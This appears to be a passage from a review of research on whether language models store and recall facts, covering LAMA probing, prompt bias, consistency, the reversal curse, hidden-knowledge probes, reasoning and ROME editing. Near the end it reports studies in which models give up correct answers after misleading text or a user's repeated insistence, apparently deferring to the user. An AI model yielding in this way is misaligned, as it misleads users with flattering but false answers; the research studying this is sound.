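Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting them into templates. They made more templates by translating templates into German and back, then kept those that worked best on a separate set of Wikidata facts. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than LAMA's "x is affiliated with the y religion". Using the best template for each relation raised BERT-large's score from 32.3% to 39.4%, and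 using a weighted combination of templates raised it to 43.9%.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a program to choose the words of the prompt. The program starts with the subject, a row of five or seven placeholder words and the blank. At each step it calculates which replacements for one of these words would probably make the right answers to a set of training facts more likely, tests the most promising ones and keeps the best. The resulting prompts are gibberish, such as "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___" for the kind of music Hall Overton played. Yet BERT-base scored 43.3% with such prompts, against 31.1% with LAMA's, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than previously estimated.

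This conclusion assumes that a prompt cannot pick up the test answers from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues found that it can, even though the two sets had no facts in common. In LAMA, 72% of the answers about continents are Antarctica and 60% of the native languages are French, and the answers in the training facts are also uneven. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% without any language model. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. For instance, it learned that anything with "football" in its name is likely to be a member of FIFA.

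To see whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues built a search method of their own, OptiPrompt. It does not choose words at all but directly adjusts the lists of numbers that the model would normally receive in place of words. For each relation r it minimises

$$\text{loss}(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log P\big(o_i \mid t_r(s_i)\big)$$

where s_i and o_i are the subject and the right answer of the i-th of m training facts, and t_r(s_i) is the prompt with that subject filled in. The loss shrinks as the right answers become more probable. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so only the prompt can learn.

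They then ran the same search on a copy of BERT-base with random weights, which cannot contain any facts. OptiPrompt still got 19.9% of the questions right, compared with 50.8% on the real BERT-base. AutoPrompt got none right on the random network, but some of its correct answers on the real BERT-base may still have been guesses. For six relations, it had found prompts that made the real model give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts produced "bishop" for every person whose position LAMA asked about.

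Finally, Zhong and colleagues split LAMA into "easy" facts, which they could predict from the training facts alone, and "hard" facts, which they could not. The table gives BERT-base's scores in percent.

| Prompts | Easy | Hard | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best templates | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
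| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

Compared with LAMA's templates, AutoPrompt gained almost 27 points on easy facts and only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of the knowledge it seemed to uncover probably came from the training facts, not BERT. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is harder to dismiss, although Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable in ways they did not try. BERT also got nearly a quarter of the hard facts right with LAMA's templates, which nobody had fitted to any training facts.

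### A test with evenly spread answers

Handwritten templates can favour certain answers too. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* with a new test, WIKI-UNI. It covers the same 41 relations as the Wikidata part of LAMA, but within each relation every answer occurs equally often. To build it, they drew facts from Wikidata at random and counted how often each answer occurred. They discarded answers rarer than the median and cut the others down to the median number of facts, which left about 70,000 facts.

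If a model looks up each fact, its answers should be far more varied on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. BERT-large's answers were not, as these averages across relations show (in percent).

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the most common right answer | 22.04 | 1.68 |
| Facts covered by the five most common right answers | 48.03 | 7.78 |
| Cases covered by BERT-large's five most common predictions | 57.93 | 52.18 |
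| BERT-large's P@1 | 30.36 | 16.47 |

BERT-large kept giving the same few answers, and its accuracy fell by almost half. For more than half of the relations, the correlation between its predictions on the two tests was above 0.8. The accuracy of RoBERTa-large, a similar model with different training, fell from 23.65% to 13.59%.

Cao and colleagues next hid the subject, giving BERT-large sentences such as "___ was born in ___" and recording the probabilities it assigned to answers for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these probabilities had a correlation above 0.6 with those it assigned when it could see the subject. They called this "guided guessing", meaning that the prompt determines which answers are likely and the subject only moderately changes their probabilities.

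This would also explain why some prompts do better than others. For each kind of prompt, Cao and colleagues compared the predictions without a subject to the right answers in LAMA, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. Prompts with a smaller divergence scored higher. For the city where someone worked, LAMA's template "x used to work in y" scored 11.0%, while "x was born in y", which Jiang and colleagues had found in their search, scored 40.3%. The second template is about birthplaces, but the cities that BERT-large tends to name as birthplaces happen to match the cities where LAMA's subjects worked, with a divergence of 2.2 compared with 19.1 for the original template.

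Solved examples in the prompt also helped only superficially, by showing BERT-large what type of answer to give. Ten examples, such as a sentence giving Barack Obama's birthplace, raised its score on LAMA from 30.36% to 36.23%. But when Cao and colleagues ranked the right answer only against others of its type, such as other cities, the examples moved it up in 33% of cases and down in 31%.

### How much guessing can explain

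After these experiments, a LAMA score cannot serve as a count of stored facts. But they do not show that BERT had stored none. If a program gave one fixed answer per relation on WIKI-UNI, it would score at most 1.68% on average, and BERT-large's 16.47% is about ten times that. Jiang and colleagues had made a similar check on LAMA by computing accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaging:

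$$A_r = \frac{1}{|O_r|} \sum_{o \in O_r} \frac{c_o}{n_o}$$

Here O_r is the set of distinct answers for relation r, n_o is the number of facts with answer o, and c_o is the number of those facts that the model gets right. A model that always gives the most common answer scores only 2.2% by this measure, because it fails on every other answer. BERT-large scored 25.7% with LAMA's templates, so it must have used the subject.

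Some of the 16.47% could still come from guesses based on the subject's name, as with the Fiat Multipla, because Cao and colleagues did not remove questions with helpful names from WIKI-UNI. But guessing may not account for the whole fall from 30.36%. LAMA's Wikidata facts come with matching passages from Wikipedia, which BERT was trained on. WIKI-UNI's facts are drawn at random from Wikidata and may include more obscure subjects that were absent from BERT's training data.

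A prompt's bias can also hide facts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, removed it by subtraction:

$$\tilde{V}_{T(x)} = V_{T(x)} - V_{T(\cdot)}$$

V_{T(x)} is the hidden state at the blank, before the model converts it into scores for words, when the prompt T contains the subject x. V_{T(·)} is the hidden state at the same place when the subject is hidden. With the template for religion, BERT-base had predicted that Albanians were Christian, but after the subtraction it predicted LAMA's answer, Muslim. It also no longer predicted that the ice hockey goaltender Tuukka Rask was a forward. Scores on LAMA fell because the bias had raised them, but the recovered answers suggest that BERT-base held information that the prompt had obscured.

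Xu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the bias alone would produce. With LAMA's templates and a list of possible answers to choose from, BERT-base scored 37.1% on LAMA and 20.0% on WIKI-UNI. Always giving the answer that the prompt is biased towards would have scored 5.2% and 1.1%. With OptiPrompt, the bias alone would have scored 16.5% on LAMA, out of a total of 49.4%. So the bias is a much bigger problem for prompts optimised by a program than for prompts written by people.

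### The same question in other words

If answers depend heavily on the prompt, they should change when someone rewords it. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with ParaRel, a collection of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. Experts had checked that the templates for each relation meant the same. For a fact whose relation has n templates, consistency is the share of template pairs that produce the same answer:

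$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{k<l} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_k = \hat{y}_l]$$

where ŷ_k is the model's answer to template k. It does not matter whether the answer is correct.

BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1%, even though it chose only from a list of possible answers. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with "Amsterdam", but its answers to other phrasings made him native to Madagascar and a "Luxembourg-born person". Consistency ranged from 92% for the relation "capital of" to 44% for "owned by". *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) later found considerably lower consistency in languages other than English.

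How much BERT-large knows therefore depends on how many wordings of a question it must answer correctly. It answered 65.7% of the questions correctly under at least one template, 48.1% under LAMA's original template and 29.5% under all of them. Petroni and colleagues' argument about better wordings favours the highest figure, but with an average of almost nine attempts per fact, some of the successes will be luck. The lowest figure is closer to the standard set by Calderon and colleagues, who require a model to succeed every time. It is only modestly above the 23.1% scored by always giving the most common answer, and RoBERTa-large scored slightly below that baseline, at 22.5%.

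A model that answers inconsistently might have stored the fact but produce it only for some wordings of the query. A model can also be consistent without having stored any facts, as a program that always gives the same answer would be. Still, BERT-large was more consistent on facts that it got right at least once (65.2%) than on those it never got right (48.1%), which fits the idea that it had stored some of them.

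### Whether the objections apply to current models

These experiments used models with fewer than 400 million weights, apart from some later work by Xu and colleagues on Llama 2, which has seven billion. Nearly all were fill-in-the-blank models. Cao and colleagues left out GPT-type models for lack of space, and noted that these work quite differently.

The objection about names is to the test questions, so it barely applies to newer tests such as SimpleQA, where a model can rarely guess the answer from a name.

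The results on negation and misleading words are tied more closely to the old models. BERT had learned only to fill in blanks, and it learned to handle negation in Kassner and Schütze's artificial text after a little training on true and false sentences. Today's instruction-tuned models have had far more training of this general kind. They can also decline to answer, whereas LAMA forced a model to name something. Kassner and Schütze considered this a key problem with the test. Their figures for BERT therefore can't be used to estimate how often a current model confuses a statement with its denial.

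Sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many prompts for each fact and included newer, larger models. Even the best single template retrieved fewer facts than the models held, and instruction tuning worsened their recall.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording only the wrong options in a set of multiple-choice school science questions lowered accuracy by about 12% to 13% in models with one, three and eight billion weights. Frontier models were also sensitive to phrasing. But how familiar each option sounds can affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which is not a factor when the model has to answer without options. Phrasing had no significant effect in a 2026 experiment that tested whether models could recall facts they had stored.

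## Whether wrong answers mean missing facts or failed recall

BERT could often answer one wording of a question but not another, so a single wrong answer did not show whether it lacked the fact or had failed to recall it. To fix the error, developers would need more training text or a larger network if the fact was missing, but only a better way to retrieve it if the fact was already in the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and colleagues measured how often each failure occurs in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

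### Ten questions about each fact

Their test, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Each fact has ten questions. Two test encoding by giving the model the source text up to Paterson's name and asking it to supply the name. Without the text, two direct questions ask for the bassist and two reverse questions ask for the band. The other four are multiple-choice versions of the direct and reverse questions.

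Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if it was right more than half the time. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question with the source text, and as known if it passes all four questions without it. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all facts. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of encoded facts that the model recalled without thinking.

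| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled | Share of encoded facts recalled without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 65 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 37 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 24 |
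| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded almost all the facts, but failed to recall 26% and 34% of them without thinking, and 11% and 12% with thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models' errors on such facts come mostly from failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

They also argue that larger models store more facts without necessarily recalling them better, but the Gemma figures suggest that recall does improve with size. The share of encoded facts that a model recalled without thinking rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 47% in the largest, even though the facts that only a large model encodes are probably harder.

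### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Passing one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four, and this alone creates a gap. Suppose a model passes each question with probability p, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{encodes}) = 1 - (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{knows}) = p^4$$

If p is 0.93, the model is scored as encoding 99.5% of the facts but knowing only 75%, even though it performs equally well with and without the source text. Gemini 3 Pro's actual figures are close to these.

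Results on questions about the same fact are correlated, and the stronger the correlation, the smaller this effect. It would vanish if a model always passed either all the questions about a fact or none. GPT-5's results give some idea of how large the effect is. Of the facts it encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9% and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. Someone who asked only for the bassist would therefore see it fail on about 17% of encoded facts, rather than about 35%. About half of its recall failures without thinking count as failures only because the definition also requires it to name the band.

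The same arithmetic weakens one of the main findings about rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. They infer that rare facts are usually in the weights but hard to recall. But if the model passed each question with probability 0.96 for popular facts and 0.89 for rare ones, with or without the source text, and the questions were independent, it would count as encoding 99.8% and 98.8% of the facts and recalling 85% and 63%. A modest difference in difficulty across all the questions could therefore look like a special problem with recall.

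Calderon and colleagues checked that their conclusions hold at other pass marks, up to 99% right answers. This does not answer the objection, because a stricter pass mark does not change the "at least one" and "all four" criteria. They also compared questions worded closely to Wikipedia with more natural ones and found no significant difference in 104 tests. This shows that neither wording is harder on average, but a model could still pass the two wordings for different facts.

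The objection does not apply to some results, because they compare scores under the same standard. GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, although in both cases it had to answer two wordings correctly. Thinking also raised the share of facts it knew by 22 percentage points, as measured by the same four questions.

### Whether the source text gives answers away

The encoding figures may also include answers that a model worked out from clues in the source text instead of remembering. That text is typically about 100 words long. When the missing answer is the name of a founder of the band Love and Money, the text includes the band's home city, the year it formed and the names of the other three founders.

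The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so most answers are not obvious from the text. This is some evidence that Calderon and colleagues' precautions against guessing worked. Larger models, however, have learned more related facts and may combine them to guess an answer without writing out any reasoning. Having them complete paragraphs about events too recent to be in their training text would show how often they guess correctly.

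Even if the figures are right, they apply to the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very likely include in training. They do not show that models have also stored the much more obscure facts in closed-book tests such as SimpleQA, where larger models still have a clear advantage.

### Questions asked backwards

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the trouble with reverse questions in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They had GPT-4 invent names and descriptions of celebrities, paired them at random, and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model that was then given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than any random word. A database, by contrast, can use a single triple to answer queries about either its subject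 or its object.

The way models learn is part of the cause. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, compared Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in blanks. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts come up only rarely. They trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, which greatly improved answers to reverse questions.

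Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse differently, calling it "a recall problem" in a summary of their work. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Models could therefore recognise answers that they could not produce.

But a model can answer the multiple-choice question without a link from the bassist to the band. Once "Love and Money" appears among the options, it can check that option by going from the band to the bassist, the direction it learned. The result shows that the fact is in the weights in some form, but not that the model has stored it in both directions. If the link from bassist to band is missing, "failed recall" understates the problem. Berglund and colleagues' experiment also suggests that this link is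 missing, because training on the forward sentence did not make the reverse answer any more probable.

### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Researchers can only guess whether and how often a Wikipedia fact appeared in a model's training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. After pretraining, they trained the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on questions about the rest.

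In a companion paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series (2023), models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly when the training text contained one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order. When it contained five versions of each biography, with different wordings and sentence orders, they answered more than 96.6% correctly. When pretraining also included questions and answers, the models scored over 85% even with a single biography per person.

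Models can reproduce such biographies word for word and still be unable to answer questions about them. This is the clearest evidence that a model can encode a fact without being able to recall it. It also strengthens the case that rare facts are hard to recall, which WikiProfile alone leaves uncertain. A popular fact appears on the web in many wordings, while a rare one may appear only in a single sentence that other sites copy.

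The experiment weakens the comparison with lost keys, though. Later practice with questions did not teach the models to retrieve facts they had memorised from single biographies. The problem arose when they learned the facts, so the remedy was more varied text in pretraining. Calderon and colleagues are more hopeful about improvements after pretraining.

### Right answers that a model never gives

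Another way to find facts that a model does not express is to look at its hidden states. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, did this with three models of seven to nine billion weights. They asked about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and added the right answer if the model had not given it. They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

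$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega_q|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega_q} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big]$$

Here Ω_q is the set of all pairs of a right answer a and a wrong answer ã to question q, and S is the score. K is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Some scores were external, such as the probability that the model would generate the answer, or the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe that the researchers trained on the model's hidden states for other questions. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external score does.

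One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never answered "Volvo Buses". It ranked only three of eight pairs correctly by these probabilities, while the probe ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" at the top.

On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. In 9% of questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

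However, the probe is given the right answer and only has to recognise it, as in a multiple-choice question. The measured amount of hidden knowledge also depends on how well other methods bring it out. Asking the models whether an answer was true worked better than relying on the probability that they would generate it. The gap between asking and probing was only 14% for Llama 3, compared with 57% for Gemma 2. A better question might reveal more of what the probe found.

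### What thinking contributes

Thinking should not matter much for a question like who played bass in a band, because there is nothing to work out. Yet it helps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared three models with thinking on and off. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If c of n answers to a question are right, the estimate for that question is

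$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Thinking raised pass@k for every model, and at high k it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA Verified. Multi-step questions did not benefit more than simple ones, but there were too few multi-step questions to be sure.

Part of the benefit of thinking comes from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was still 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. A single "Let me think." helped less, and scores eventually fell when the repetitions became very long.

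Related facts also help. In another experiment, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with thinking off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, it first wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal, but correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings.

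Recall is also hard to separate from inference in the Nepal example, since continuing a list of kings involves a little of both. The meaningless sentences are better evidence of recall because they contain no clues. Thinking can also help with reverse questions because models often list possible answers while they think, which may let them check each one in the direction they learned the fact. In WikiProfile, thinking reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reverse questions from nine percentage points to two.

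Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to think recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know without thinking, and no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This fits the idea that thinking mainly helps recall, but encoded facts are probably also easier to infer or guess. The researchers add that thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. But the model failed more often on rare facts without thinking, and thinking repaired a smaller share of those failures, about 55% compared with 73% for popular facts.

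Training also affects how much reasoning helps models recall facts. When the researchers only prompted Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models found more right answers but gave them less consistently. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four models that had been trained to reason, using quiz and search questions. They found that even these models did not reason about facts as well as they could unless told to think step by step, an instruction they did not need for mathematics.

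Thinking also carries a risk, because a model can invent the facts it uses as reminders. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search tool. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of cases when all the facts were correct and in 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably lead to more invented facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and still found a difference, though a smaller one.

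### Training models to recall

Unlike thinking, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. The model tries out answers, and the training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used it on three models with seven or eight billion weights each. The models had to answer without reasoning and were rewarded only for right answers. The researchers removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so this training could not have supplied the answers.

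After training, accuracy on three sets of questions rose by an average of about 27% in relative terms. Llama 3.1's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. To find out where the gains came from, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each question before training. Among the Natural Questions items that the models first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those whose right answer had appeared in nine to 16 of the samples, and 6% to 13% of those whose right answer had never appeared.

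With 256 attempts at each question, the original models found almost as many right answers as the trained ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that training made the models much more likely to give right answers they could already produce, and did not add facts. The result probably overstates how much the original models had stored, because some right answers in 256 attempts will be lucky guesses.

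Earlier methods for optimising prompts, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, raised BERT's scores partly by picking up which answers were common in the training facts. Reinforcement learning might do the same, but two results count against this. The gains carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on. Ordinary training on the questions and answers used for reinforcement learning, which could have taught the same patterns, made Llama slightly worse on Natural Questions and improved the other two models by less than three percentage points.

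On SimpleQA, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain, and Llama's score fell from 5.4% to 4.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models gave so few right answers that they earned too few rewards to learn from. Missing facts could explain the result equally well. A model with eight billion weights has probably never stored most facts this obscure, so practice could not help it recall them.

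### Known facts that a conversation can dislodge

All these tests ask questions in isolation, but in practice a question often follows other text, some of which may be wrong. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. For instance, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other AI agents agreed on Palis. Misleading text of this kind reduced its accuracy on the 995 questions from 100% to 33.8%. In further tests on four models, misleading text was less likely to change an answer if the model had also been consistent on related facts, such as other details of Viana's career.

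In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such fragility in the hidden states of 16 models. They asked for the same information in different wordings, formats, contexts and languages, and measured how far the hidden state just before the answer moved each time. Qwen2.5-7B kept giving the right answer in 83.8% of cases where the hidden state had been relatively stable, compared with 66.3% where it had not. Larger models were not always more stable. The Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights was more accurate than the one with 14 billion (81.1% compared with 78.4%), but its average stability score was lower (0.480 compared with 0.545). These results are correlations, so they do not show that the movement causes the errors.

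A wrong answer under pressure does not mean that the model has lost the fact. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then insisted on a false answer for up to four turns. Llama 3.2 with three billion weights gave in on 300 of 313 questions. The researchers asked 46 of these questions again. The model answered 16 correctly when it could still see the whole conversation, and 42 when a neutral exchange had replaced the argument. The weights were the same throughout, so the model had not lost those facts. It may have been deferring to the user rather than failing to recall them.

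A small DeepSeek model accepted the false answer almost as often, in 62 of 67 cases, but it gave the right answer every time when the researchers asked again in the same conversation. Six larger models answered correctly in 79 of 87 cases when asked again in the same conversation and in 75 after a fresh start, so the kind of lasting confusion seen in Llama may mainly affect particular small models.

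## Whether a fact has a place in the network where it can be read or changed

A database administrator can find the row with Dante's birthplace and overwrite it. The tests described so far can show that a model's weights contain such a fact, but not which of the billions of weights hold it. Since 2020 researchers have tried to locate those weights, and several groups have changed the weights they identified to see whether the model's answer changes too.

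### A memory of keys and values

The search has centred on the feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of the weights in a standard model. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a memory:

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \max(0,\; x \cdot k_i)$$

Here x is the hidden state that enters the layer. Each row of the matrix K is a key, k_i, and the corresponding row of V is its value, v_i. The layer takes the dot product of x with each key to measure how well they match, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the values weighted by the resulting strengths, m_i. Unlike a database query, which either matches a row or does not, the layer also counts partial matches, and every matching key contributes to the result.

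A toy example shows how such a layer could supply Dante's birthplace. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers. The first is high when the text is about Dante, the second when it calls for a birthplace, and the third when it is about a French person. At the end of "Dante was born in", x is (1, 1, 0). The layer has three keys, and each value lists the points it adds to the scores of Florence, Rome and Paris. (In a real model a value changes the hidden state, and later steps turn that change into scores.)

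| Pattern | Key | Match with x | Strength | Value | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante's birthplace | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Anyone's birthplace | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| A French person's birthplace | (−2, 1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0) |

Florence ends up with 4 points and Rome and Paris with 1 each, which the softmax function turns into probabilities of 91% for Florence and 4.5% each for the other two. Without the first memory, Florence would get only 16%. If someone changed that memory's value to (0, 2, 0), Rome would get 98%. But a sentence about Dante's death, with x = (1, 0, 0), activates that memory's key at half strength, so the change would push the answer to that sentence towards Rome as well.

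Geva and colleagues then looked at what real keys respond to, in a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they gave graduate students the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the higher layers responded more to topics, such as TV shows. None of the researchers' examples is a fact about a particular person or place.

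The values were harder to interpret. In the top layers, a value's highest-ranked word matched the actual next word in its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but it leaves most values unexplained. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the word the layer ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single memory. Unlike in the toy example, a real answer usually comes from hundreds of memories.

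### Tracing a fact through the layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a particular fact enters a language model's computation. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___".

In the first run, the model completes the sentence normally and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" before these reach the first layer. The model loses information about the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one hidden state to its saved value. The indirect effect of that state is how much of the answer's probability comes back:

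$$\text{IE} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states in the last layers, just before the answer, helped, as expected. The new finding was that restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name ("Needle"), brought back 8.7 points. At this token, restoring only the contributions of feed-forward layers brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only those of attention layers brought back 1.6.

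They inferred from this that when the model processes "Needle", feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add facts about the Space Needle to the hidden state, and attention layers later copy the relevant one to the end of the sentence. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site in diffusion models, which do not have to generate text from left to right.

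### Rewriting one association

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one matrix, W, that contains the values in a single feed-forward layer. To make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location, ROME changes W so that it returns a new value v\* when it receives the Space Needle's key k\*.

The researchers obtain the key by placing the name after 50 short random texts and averaging the layer's activity at its last token. They find the value by a search. It must make the model complete the sentence with "Paris", while changing its continuation of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. The new matrix is

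$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is exactly v\*. The term C⁻¹ directs the change away from keys that other text commonly uses. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, hence "rank-one". It can nevertheless alter all of the roughly ten million numbers in W, so ROME adds one association to a matrix that many others share. It does not replace a separate record.

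The researchers tested the edits on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The first success rate is how often the edit makes the new answer, "medicine", more probable than the old one, "physics", in the edited sentence. The second applies the same test to rewordings of that sentence. The third is how often the old answer remains more probable than the new one for similar subjects, such as another physicist. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three rates, which is low if any of them is low. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL in percent.

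| Method | Edited sentence | Rewordings | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Further training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME was the only method tested that changed the model's answers to reworded prompts without also changing its answers about many similar subjects. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Edits also worked best at the location identified by tracing, the last token of the subject in the middle layers. However, the scoring is lenient because it compares only two answers, and neither has to be the model's first choice.

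ROME's key contains only the subject, and its value contains both the relation and the object. Editing "The Space Needle is in" therefore leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" unchanged, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both takes two edits. This resembles the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A".

MEMIT later extended the approach by spreading its changes over several layers, and it can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit added a constraint meant to protect the model's other knowledge. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgments.

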